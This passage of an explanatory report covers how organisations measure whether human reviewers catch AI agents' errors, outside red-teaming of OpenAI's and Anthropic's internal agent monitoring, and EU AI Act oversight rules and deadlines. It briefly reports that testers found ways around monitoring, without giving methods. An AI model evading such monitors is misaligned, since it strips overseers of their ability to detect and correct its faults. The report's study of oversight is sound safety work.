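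That is much better than people did in the experiments on finished work, where they caught 44% to 54% of faults, although those participants weren't clinicians checking medical records. If reviewers corrected half of Sonnet 5's wrong answers, they would be right about 73% of the time. The arrangement's reliability would drop from 86% to about 81%, which still meets the target. For GPT-5.6-Luna, the same calculation gives a reviewer success rate of 83%, below the 89% required.

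Chatrath and colleagues publish this minimum for every system that qualified, so an organisation can test whether its own reviewers meet it. A hospital that wanted to use GPT-5.4, for example, could plant wrong answers among the cases sent to its clinicians and check whether the clinicians get at least 81% of all reviewed cases right.

The method also shows the limits of adding more review. If reviewers are right 90% of the time, sending them every case gives 90% reliability, and no threshold in this study did better. To reach a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to a person. The 76% target leaves up to a quarter of audits wrong, so a hospital that wanted high reliability would need better reviewers or a better agent.

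### Tests by outsiders

Organisations can test automated monitors in the same ways. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and attempts to defeat the monitoring. A recorded incident works like a planted error, because the company already knows the monitor should flag it.

A company that tests its own monitoring may miss the same weaknesses it missed when building the system, so some companies also let outsiders test it. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that METR found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI has since said it has patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim, according to *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System*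 (Claims Journal, 2026).

A similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in early 2026 also found new vulnerabilities. METR (2026) says that Anthropic has patched some of them, and that none severely undermines the main claims in the company's published risk report. Such tests are good at finding ways around monitoring, but they don't measure how often monitoring catches everyday faults, because the testers look for weaknesses instead of sampling ordinary work.

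### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act's oversight rules cover only "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending and education. The rules would probably cover an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that only pays suppliers.

Article 14 applies mainly to providers, the companies that develop these systems. Providers must design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware that they may tend to rely on it too much, interpret its output, and override that output or stop the system. The level of oversight should match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it.

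Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. In a legal overview in Langer and colleagues' seminar report, Anne Lauber-Rönsberg notes that the overseers can be employees who use the system for their own work, and that the Act doesn't require private users to oversee anything.

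These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), and it postponed them. The text published by the Council of the EU (2026) sets two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or lending.
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

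Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

Articles 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act don't require anyone to measure what share of a system's errors its overseers catch. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", but doesn't set a minimum share or prescribe a test. Article 15 requires providers to declare how accurate the system is, which doesn't show how many of its errors a person will catch. An organisation could therefore appoint a trained overseer, give them a working stop button and keep every log without finding out how many errors that person misses.

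Two widely used standards don't require organisations to measure a catch rate either. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires organisations to decide what they need to measure and how. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends that organisations define, assess and document their human oversight processes. A company could use planted errors to satisfy either standard, but it could also choose a weaker measure.

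Regulators can be more specific. EU aviation rules, for example, set a minimum catch rate for baggage screeners. A single minimum would be harder to set for AI oversight, because the faults in a loan decision have little in common with those in a medical device. Regulators could instead require each organisation to measure and justify its own catch rate and false-alarm rate. The amending regulation requires the European Commission to request technical standards for high-risk systems without undue delay, and the Commission must also publish guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. The standards or the guidelines could still specify how an organisation should test its overseers.
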